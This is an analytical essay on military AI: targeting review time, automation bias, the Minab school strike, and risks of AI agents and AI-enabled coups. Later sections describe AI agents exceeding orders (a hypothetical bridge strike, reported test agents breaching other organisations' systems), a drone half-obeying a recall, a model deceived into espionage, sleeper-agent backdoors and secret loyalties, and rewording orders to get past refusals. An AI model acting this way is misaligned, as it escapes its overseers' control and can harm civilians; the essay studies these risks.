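Suppose a headquarters has twelve reviewers, and each can spend six hours a day on review. Together they have 4,320 minutes.

| Targets per day | Time for each, with one reviewer per target | Time for each, with two reviewers per target |
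|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 400 | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2,000 | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 10,000 | 26 seconds | 13 seconds |

A reviewer who has 86 minutes for a target can compare old and new satellite images and ask whether anyone has visited the place, but a reviewer who has two minutes can only read the summary. The headquarters would need 480 reviewers to spend as much time on each of 2,000 targets as it used to spend on each of 50.

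When a longer list leaves less time to review each target, wrong approvals increase faster than the length of the list. If 2 percent of proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers with 86 minutes per target catch four errors out of five, a daily list of 50 would lead to one wrong approval every five days. If reviewers with two minutes per target catch only one error in five, a daily list of 2,000 would lead to 32 wrong approvals a day. The second list is 40 times as long but leads to 160 times as many wrong approvals.

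Armies often buy this kind of software so that they need fewer people. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes an American army corps that used one such system, Maven, in exercises. About twenty people did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the Iraq war. The corps hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each person 72 seconds per decision.

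These figures are less alarming for targets that don't move. Analysts can study a bridge or a barracks years before a war, so the number of attacks on the first day doesn't show how much time they spent on each target. The main concern is then whether anyone looks at the target again shortly before the attack.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot choose a method that leaves no time for checking and then claim that checking was not feasible. This argument is convincing when the attacker chooses the day the war starts, but weaker when a unit is under fire and must find the guns shelling it.

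### Links that skip a headquarters

Traditionally, a drone team that spots an enemy gun reports it to its company, and the report passes through the battalion to the brigade, which assigns an artillery battery. If each step takes ten minutes, the gun may be gone before the shells land, because gun crews move soon after firing. Software that links sensors directly to weapons avoids this delay by matching the sighting with the nearest free battery and sending the coordinates there as soon as one person approves.

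The British Army tested Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. The army said the system could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. A human reportedly still approves each attack, though according to Human Rights Watch, officials have not ruled out more autonomy later.

The headquarters that the link skips may have known a reason not to fire. The battalion might have had a patrol in the wood beside the gun, or the brigade might have just agreed to let ambulances through. A single reviewer is also more likely to miss an error than several independent ones.

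Whether this amounts to a bypass depends on the orders in force. If the brigade commander has reserved the decision on every attack near the town, and the link sends such a target straight to a battery, which fires, the force has attacked without the decision the rules require from him. If the brigade only passed messages along, nobody has lost authority, but a useful check is gone. Engineers could keep the brigade informed and let it cancel an attack. That would put the brigade on the loop, but it would have only as much time to object as the battery needs to fire.

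### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly, or even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right, but it failed to report some events that the instruments showed. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of those events, while students without it noticed 97 percent.

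In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer and could change it after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If officers behave in the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at reviewing its recommendations. But the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so officers may behave differently.

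The choice of participants may matter a great deal. Nine of the thirteen relevant studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, but several of the nine used online workers with no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. People who earn a small fee per task have little reason to examine the machine's advice carefully. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

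Officers have a reason to check recommendations, but they may lack the time. ARI cites research in which people under time pressure were less likely to examine a recommendation and more likely to accept it unchecked. Few researchers have studied soldiers directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, gives reasons to expect officers to trust machines too readily, including time pressure and too little technical training. It also notes that rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine can do just as much harm. Hurried officers will therefore probably approve some recommendations they should reject, but the experiments do not show how many.

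### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing away from the airport and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so someone had to compare readings from a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The navy's investigators concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation.

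The chain of command worked as the rules intended. The captain had the authority to defend his ship, and he told the admiral commanding the task force what he was about to do. The admiral agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. But the admiral relied on the same mistaken report as the captain, so his agreement added almost no protection.

Supporters of decision-support software can fairly cite this case, because a program that displayed the word "climbing" beside the aircraft might have saved 290 people. The case also shows that a person's approval is not a safeguard in itself, because the crew of the *Vincennes* overrode correct data without realising it.

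### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an account of the Israeli military's targeting in Gaza, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It described a system called Lavender that scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. A related system, Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. Human Rights Watch repeats the magazine's claim that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name and often checked only that the target was male. One officer said he contributed nothing except a stamp of approval.

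An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. The magazine also reported that the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence from different sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. In both accounts, software helps to produce a name and a person then checks it, but the accounts differ on how much the software does and how thorough the check is.

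The officers' accounts are detailed and largely consistent, which makes them credible. But the officers were anonymous, and they may have described only what particular units did in the worst weeks of the war. The military has an interest in denying their accounts, and outsiders cannot inspect its records.

The magazine reported that the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90 percent accurate, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If that is right, senior officers knowingly delegated much of the decision to the software, and the 20-second check made the result look like individual judgement.

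### Maven and the school at Minab

American forces used Maven heavily in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, that the military used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes.

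On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Within two weeks, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command, which carried out the strike, declined to comment on AI's role.

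The Pentagon has investigated the strike on the Iranian school but has not published its findings. In the autumn, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to withhold them until after the elections at the earliest, and they do not seem to have been released by early December. The fullest account therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg News for an investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

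According to these officials, people made the original mistake. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as military. Satellite images had shown the changes to the site for almost a decade. One analyst noted them as early as 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

Planners then entered the site into Maven with its old label, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The officials said some of Central Command's staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its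 software was at fault.

The officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. One person reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each.

Albergotti's sources blame people more firmly. In their account, the compound would have come from a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at the site again a day or two before the strike. They could have asked for software to compare new images with old ones, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform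 contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, staff disregarded a correct warning from a machine, which is close to the opposite of automation bias.

None of this reporting shows that AI decided on its own to attack a school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reaches the same conclusion. The reporting also does not establish whether Maven's ranking put the site on the first day's list or whether planners would have chosen it anyway. Claude's part in this strike is unknown, as are what the approving commander saw and how long he looked at it.

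The database would have contained the wrong label even without Maven, so calling the strike an AI error would be misleading. The software probably contributed by letting staff prepare so many targets so quickly, and by giving some of them the impression that it had checked information that nobody had checked. People are still responsible for the schedule and the staffing. United Nations investigators said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

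### Whether people still decide

Former American commanders generally say these tools help analysts. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command until 2019, told Schogol that his forces often left information unused because they had too few people to process it. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command during the Iran war, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when.

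Even if Cooper's statement is true of every strike, we learn little from it about how carefully anyone decided. Deptula's distinction is hard to apply because the same software can support one officer and control another. An officer with an hour, the original images and a colleague who knows the district can use a recommendation as a starting point, while an officer with 20 seconds and a summary can do little except agree.

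Whether the tools reduce error also depends on the task. Software is much better than people at comparing coordinates with a no-strike list, a check that could have prevented the Kunduz hospital attack. It can be worse at recognising what is in a picture. Military Times gives Maven's accuracy at identifying objects as roughly 60 percent, and Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that human analysts managed 84 percent. The software may well have improved since then.

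More accurate targeting could still kill more civilians if it leads to many more attacks. If a force carries out 100 strikes and 4 percent hit the wrong target, it makes four such mistakes. If software cuts the error rate to 1 percent but the force carries out 1,000 strikes, it makes ten. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars and thinks it may prove safer overall, but acknowledges that automation could produce deadly errors on a large scale.

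After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg News that they had already caught some anomalies. This use of the software seems the most promising, because a false alarm takes up only an analyst's time. But it helps only if staff act on the warnings, and according to CNN's sources, staff ignored warnings before the Minab strike.

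An army could assess how carefully its officers check the software's recommendations by recording how often they reject one. A rejection rate near zero might mean that the software is excellent or that officers are approving recommendations without reading them. To tell which, the army could insert known errors into the list during exercises and count how many the officers catch. Neither the American nor the Israeli military seems to have published such figures.

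## AI systems that exceed their orders or obey false ones

A commander approved the attack on the school at Minab, even if he checked little. Software can also cause an attack that nobody with authority approved. It may pursue its assigned goal in ways its commander never intended, or take a series of permitted steps that together do something nobody authorised. It may also act on a forged order, or on false information about what a genuine order allows.

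These failures are most likely with AI agents. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by planning steps, using tools such as databases or radio links, checking the results and trying again. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of an agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent would set its own sub-goals, such as where to send reconnaissance drones, and reorder them when a new radar track appeared. In older systems, engineers had to write such goals into the software before the mission. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) points out that an agent can misinterpret an instruction, whereas a drone that flies between programmed waypoints cannot.

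Officers also work from a general statement of what their commander wants, which works because they know much that the order leaves out. William Marcellino, a RAND Corporation researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, says people trust a 19-year-old marine corporal with a loaded weapon because he knows enough about the world to think "I probably shouldn't do that". Marcellino thinks current public AI lacks that knowledge.

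### A goal pursued too far

Suppose an AI agent directs a battery of guided rockets, and a commander orders it to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a bridge before dawn. Attacking the vehicles one by one would stop about 70 percent of them, while destroying the bridge would stop 98 percent. An agent that scores its plans only by the share of vehicles stopped will destroy the bridge. But under the rules of engagement, only a general may order an attack on a bridge, and the commander's brigade needs this one in the morning. The commander permitted attacks only on vehicles, so the attack on the bridge is unauthorised, even though the agent did what its scoring rewarded.

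Engineers could subtract points for destroying a bridge. With a penalty of 20, that plan would still lead by 78 points to 70. A penalty of 30 would reduce its score to 68, which would be enough that night but not on a foggy one, when the battery could stop only 60 percent of the vehicles by attacking them individually. A flat prohibition is safer, but somebody has to think of each prohibition in advance, and the software has to recognise when it applies.

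US Army Cyber Command wants AI agents that can find their own way through enemy computer networks and "neutralize" targets, for instance by disabling them, according to documents from a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE (Biddle, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, 2026). Operators could specify in advance what the agents attack and where, but the agents should work with "minimal human oversight" and report back as little as possible (Help Net Security, *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, 2026).

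Even an agent that attacks the right target could do other harm. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether an agent might also disable an American water utility while passing through it, if the enemy was using the utility as a base. With so few reports, the commander might learn of this only from the utility. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover cyber weapons. Nobody outside the programme seems to know whether it has produced a working tool. The command did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing unintended damage.

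### The drone that never killed its operator

The best-known story about a military AI system exceeding its orders is not true. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulation. In PolitiFact's summary of his account, a drone had learned in training that destroying missile sites was the preferred result, but a human had the final say. When the human refused permission, the drone attacked him. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower he used.

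On 2 June the society added a correction to its website, after Hamilton told it that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Air Force denied running any such simulation and that Hamilton confirmed "we've never run that experiment".

Even as a thought experiment, the story works only if the weapon is badly designed. If the drone needed the operator's approval to fire, it could not have fired at him. Destroying the tower would have cut off his approvals as well as his refusals, so it would have helped the drone only if the designers had let it treat silence as permission. The worry is still reasonable, because a program that earns points for one result may treat a person's refusal as an obstacle. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human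 Operator to Accomplish Mission* notes that OpenAI had reported similar behaviour by AI agents in a 2016 paper.

Better evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) and then Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed that AI agents under test, though not weapon systems, had accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent and acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", which makes this a real case of AI pursuing a goal too far. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). At that rate, about one incident per 47,000 runs, an army that tested an agent a few thousand times could easily miss such a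 failure.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose two countries have agreed to a ceasefire, and one of them uses an AI agent to keep its air defences ready. The agent may move launchers within its district, switch on radars, send surveillance drones along its own side of the border and bring ammunition forward without asking anyone. One night it takes ten such steps to improve readiness. Officers across the border see all this activity, conclude that an attack is coming and fire first. The agent had permission for each step, but nobody on its side had authorised a threat to the neighbour.

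A supervisor who checked each step separately would probably have allowed them all. If each step carried a 3 percent risk of provoking the neighbour, and he accepted any risk below 5 percent, he would have approved ten steps with a combined risk of about 26 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). This assumes the risks are independent, but the combined risk is likely to be higher because a launcher near the border looks more threatening with ammunition beside it.

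Burak Oktenli makes a similar argument in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He writes that checking each action separately misses harm that comes from the sequence, and that an agent may string together hundreds of small decisions a minute. Military staffs can also provoke an adversary unintentionally through a series of small steps. But they usually take days to do so, and the officer who moves the launchers may talk to the one who moves the ammunition and notice the pattern.

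A sequence like this can also end with a force's own weapon firing, as in Scharre's account of how a Patriot battery shot down a Hornet in 2003. An AI agent controlling a Patriot battery could switch it to automatic mode and ready its launchers without any officer noticing either change.

### Forged orders and false reports

A machine can check the codes in an order just as a launch crew does, so an enemy cannot forge an order merely by writing a convincing message. The enemy would have to steal the codes or take over the computer that sends the orders.

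False information is harder to keep out than false orders. Suppose an AI agent directs an artillery battery under a genuine order to attack enemy positions in a village once the inhabitants have left. Enemy soldiers capture a radio from a patrol and use it to report that the village is empty. The message needs no commander's code because it is a report, not an order, and the network accepts it because it comes from a known radio. The agent then has the battery shell the village, which is still full of people. The commander's order was genuine, but its condition had not been met, so the attack was unauthorised. Human gunners might also have believed the report, but one of them might have doubted that two thousand people could leave in an hour.

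Language models receive both orders and reports as text, so they may follow a sentence in a captured document that merely looks like an instruction. An attacker can also give a model a false account of its situation. In 2025, a state-sponsored Chinese group manipulated one of Anthropic's models into carrying out an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Oktenli writes that the attackers led the model to treat the work as an authorised defensive exercise. He concludes that commanders should not rely only on restraints inside a model, since an enemy who controls its inputs can get around them. This is the main argument for an authority check outside the model.

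Enemy deception can also make a system harder to correct. In a scenario that Sahoo invented, eight surveillance drones are watching a contested river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three drones accept the data. The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, and two of the three comply. The third, which has gathered the most false evidence, acknowledges the order but shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. These figures don't come from an experiment, but the scenario shows how a commander could mistake a drone's acknowledgement for obedience.

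### From a software error to an attack

Most software errors would never lead to an attack, because several other conditions must also be met. The agent must have access to a military network that leads to a weapon. The weapon must be armed and within range of something, and it must receive a release order that it accepts as valid. People must also fail to stop the attack in time.

The chance of an unauthorised attack is the chance of the original error multiplied by the chance that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. As with the launch centres, engineers can multiply separately measured failure rates only if the barriers fail independently.

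The probabilities below are invented. The middle column describes an isolated peacetime system with independent barriers. The last column describes an agent that helps run a battle and is connected to the network that carries orders.

| What must happen in one day | Isolated system | Connected agent in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| The software makes a serious error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| It has access to a network that leads to a weapon | 1 in 100 | certain |
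| The weapon accepts a release order | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The weapon is armed and in range | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Nobody stops the attack | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| All of these | 1 in a billion | 1 in 4,000 |

An army that ran a hundred of the isolated systems every day could expect one such attack in about 27,000 years, compared with about nine a year for a hundred of the connected agents. The figures in the last column are deliberately pessimistic and are not a forecast. They show how one circumstance can weaken several barriers together. The agent's network connection also lets it draft or transmit orders. In war, more weapons are armed and people have less time to object. If a false report caused the agent's error, the supervisor may be looking at the same report.

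In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error reportedly nearly led the United States to board a Chinese ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that American forces prepared to board the ship because intelligence wrongly indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that an analyst had entered information about the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, which made it look reliable.

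By the time officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake, armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were in the air. No agent acted on its own, and the boarding would presumably have been authorised. But the officers who let the preparations go ahead all relied on the same report, so their separate approvals offered little protection. The check that finally worked was independent because someone asked how the report had been written.

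### How isolated military AI really is

Sceptics can argue that the ship incident has little to do with weapons. Justin Lynch, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, told an interviewer that the analyst had used a chatbot, not an autonomous weapon or a targeting tool, and that it probably should not have been used that way. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* carried his remarks. Much military AI is narrower than a chatbot. Software that helps a missile recognise the outline of a ship has no plain-language goal to misinterpret, and nobody can send it a misleading report. If it has no connection to other networks, an error cannot spread beyond that missile.

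Hardware provides further protection. If an agent sent a bomb an arming command from a planning computer, the command should have no effect while the separate release consent signal is off. Davidovic, who wants to keep language-model agents out of much of the targeting process, concedes that there is no public evidence that the drone maker Anduril's battle-management system, Lattice, relies on them.

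Tests of language models also give the sceptics some support. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight leading models on scenarios written by experts. The models nearly always avoided using nuclear weapons, but they chose nuclear threats far more often. Their answers also often changed when the researchers repeated a scenario, so one reassuring answer is weak evidence of what the same model would recommend if asked again.

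The strongest reply to the sceptics is that their argument depends on isolation, and armed forces are giving some of that up. In its January strategy, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, promised AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). A few days later, its innovation unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that lets people command autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to do this, and perhaps the only one.

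Some of the connections already exist. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that American forces use Maven in every combatant command and that the Pentagon wants AI to help link sensors with the units that shoot. Anthropic's general-purpose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to NDTV. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes Army Cyber Command's plan for an entire network-defence team of AI agents.

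In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, repeats the Pentagon's assurance that the software does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is accurate, a person still decides whether to use a weapon.

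The sceptics are probably right that an agent on a planning network cannot fire most of today's weapons by itself. Their argument about hardware is much weaker if a commander approves an agent's mistaken recommendation, because the pilot will then have a valid order and switch on release consent himself.

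## People who could use AI to go around the chain of command

A colonel who wants to overthrow his government, or a president who wants to arrest the legislature, needs many helpers, any of whom may refuse or warn others. Machines that followed orders exactly could do most of the helpers' work.

### Why it matters that force takes many people

Suppose a plot needs 200 people who understand what is happening, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or reports it is about 1.8 percent (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). If machines replace all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 82 percent.

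Real plotters do better than this because they recruit people they trust, and because soldiers watch one another. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana for *Seizing Power* (2014), found that most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own side and to end up with the winners. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, for instance by seizing the radio station. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Their count leaves out plots abandoned for lack of helpers, so it probably understates how often the need for helpers prevents coups.

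Refusal can spread as support does. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle forbade soldiers to obey the generals, and conscripts heard his broadcast on transistor radios. Many stopped cooperating, and the revolt collapsed within days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have the lawmakers dragged out, which Yoon denied. The troops did not drag them out, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

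Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, but they often obey them, as they did at My Lai, and a leader can replace those who refuse. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and his army joined the crackdown under another commander.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram found a similar readiness to obey in the early 1960s, when he had volunteers give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage because an experimenter told them to. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 went to the highest voltage. Some volunteers may have guessed that the shocks were fake, but the difference is large. It suggests that replacing half a unit with machines would also make the remaining soldiers less likely to refuse,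 because there would be fewer people who might refuse first.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

Stanislav Petrov's job was to assess satellite warnings of missile attack and pass them up the chain of command. In 1983 he reported one as a false alarm, although the computer had given it its highest reliability rating and he later admitted he hadn't been sure he was right. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight on clouds, not missile engines. Petrov did not disobey an order to fire. Nobody can know whether he prevented a war, because his superiors might also have doubted the warning, but he did spare them from having to judge it within minutes.

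The story of Vasily Arkhipov is less certain. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had no contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm Savitsky, and B-59 surfaced.

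There is little evidence for the popular claim that three officers had to agree to a launch and that only Arkhipov refused. Other veterans disputed Orlov's account, and it is unclear whose consent the rules required. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov stressed a different moment, after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack. In both accounts the captain might have misread the situation, so the danger was probably real even if the officers never voted.

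These cases are famous because holding back was right. An officer who used the same kind of judgement to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm would have done his country great harm. Human doubt is valuable mainly when attacking by mistake would be worse than holding back by mistake, as it usually is with nuclear weapons.

### Schlesinger and Milley

In August 1974, shortly before President Nixon resigned, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger worried that Nixon might give a reckless order. Schlesinger later said he had asked military leaders to check with him before they carried out any unusual order from the White House. No written instruction is known, so the evidence is mostly recollections and press reports.

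General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took a similar step on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the Capitol. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's *Peril* (2021), he called in the senior officers of the Pentagon's command centre, told them he was part of the procedure for a nuclear launch, and had each of them confirm it. Milley later told the Senate that he knew he was not in the chain of command and had only been making sure everyone followed the existing process.

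Both men raised the question of who belongs in the chain. Schlesinger asked for something close to the usual route for ordinary operations, but a president can order a nuclear strike alone. Milley had a weaker claim, because the chairman commands no forces. He stayed within his role if he was reminding officers to consult him, but if he meant to hold up a valid order, he was giving himself a veto that neither Congress nor the president had given him. People who think Milley was right because of the president he served under might not want every later chairman to have the same power.

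### How AI could replace the people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove these human checks. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The report notes wide disagreement about when, if ever, such systems will exist, but treats five or ten years as plausible.

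Its simplest scenario needs no secrecy. A country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace many of its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. When he orders the robots to surround the legislature, some or all of them comply. He doesn't need a whole army of robots, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out.

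Drones still depend on many people. Mechanics, armourers and fuel crews could all refuse to work for a coup, but their refusal might not stop it. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Small, cheap drones need far fewer. A coup may also last only a few hours, so if crews have already armed and fuelled the drones for an exercise, their refusal comes too late.

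Replacing soldiers with machines would remove a protection even though most soldiers obey, because a plot can fail if just one soldier doesn't, as the arithmetic for 200 people shows. Soldiers who obey can also testify afterwards, which gives a leader who expects it a reason to hesitate. Machines keep records too, but he might be able to erase them.

In another scenario, the chief executive of a company that builds AI has replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI systems, and he tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation makes its successors secretly loyal to him too. Eventually an army buys robots built with the company's AI. The robots pass every test and wait for his order.

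Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that part of this is possible. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour from their larger models. But a model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that serves a particular person in situations nobody foresaw. Forethought concedes that secretly building such a loyalty into a prominent system would now be very difficult because of the amount of technical work involved. The loyalty would also have to survive several generations of training and testing. If auditors had a 20 percent chance of catching it in each of four generations, it would escape detection about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The plan therefore depends on how good the auditors are, and they may have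 weaker AI than the company they are checking.

A small group might also gain sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. The group could use it to plan a coup, design weapons, or break into the state's military robots. Breaking into many robots at once would be hard if they ran on different software, but much easier if they shared a flaw. Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the most capable AI as training costs rise and companies keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public. It notes that by April 2025, only three companies had ever led the results on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge.

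This concentration is not inevitable. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, directs the security agencies to take the most advanced models from several suppliers, which should make it harder for one group to keep a monopoly. But there are good reasons to restrict some capabilities, such as keeping them from criminals, and doing so also leaves them in fewer hands. In May 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find weaknesses in software, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

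The openly loyal army seems the most plausible of these scenarios, because a head of state has a legitimate reason to demand obedience from military machines. A secret loyalty would have to escape detection, and exclusive access would require a large lead over rivals. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so all of these scenarios are still arguments about future technology. There is much better support for their shared premise that people's power to refuse limits what leaders can do.

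### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when the person in charge tells them to break it. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its user loyally without this restraint. They argue that governments in particular should not use henchmen for work that could threaten people's freedom or lives. In their view, the law can impose duties on an AI system without giving it rights. A law-following robot would be built with something like a soldier's duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders.

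Such a robot would have some advantages over a soldier. It would not fear a court martial or feel pressure from its comrades, and it might recognise an order to fire on a crowd as unlawful even when its human supervisors were tired. But if one robot accepts an order, others that run the same model will probably accept it too.

A leader could also keep trying. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful order 99 times in 100, and each new wording is an independent attempt. After 200 wordings, he has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). A colonel who gave the same order to 200 officers, one after another, would expect one of them to report him early on. The model would also need a way to report him to someone he does not control. And if he controls the computers that hold the model, he can have engineers retrain it to obey, so the safeguard would again depend on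 the engineers refusing.

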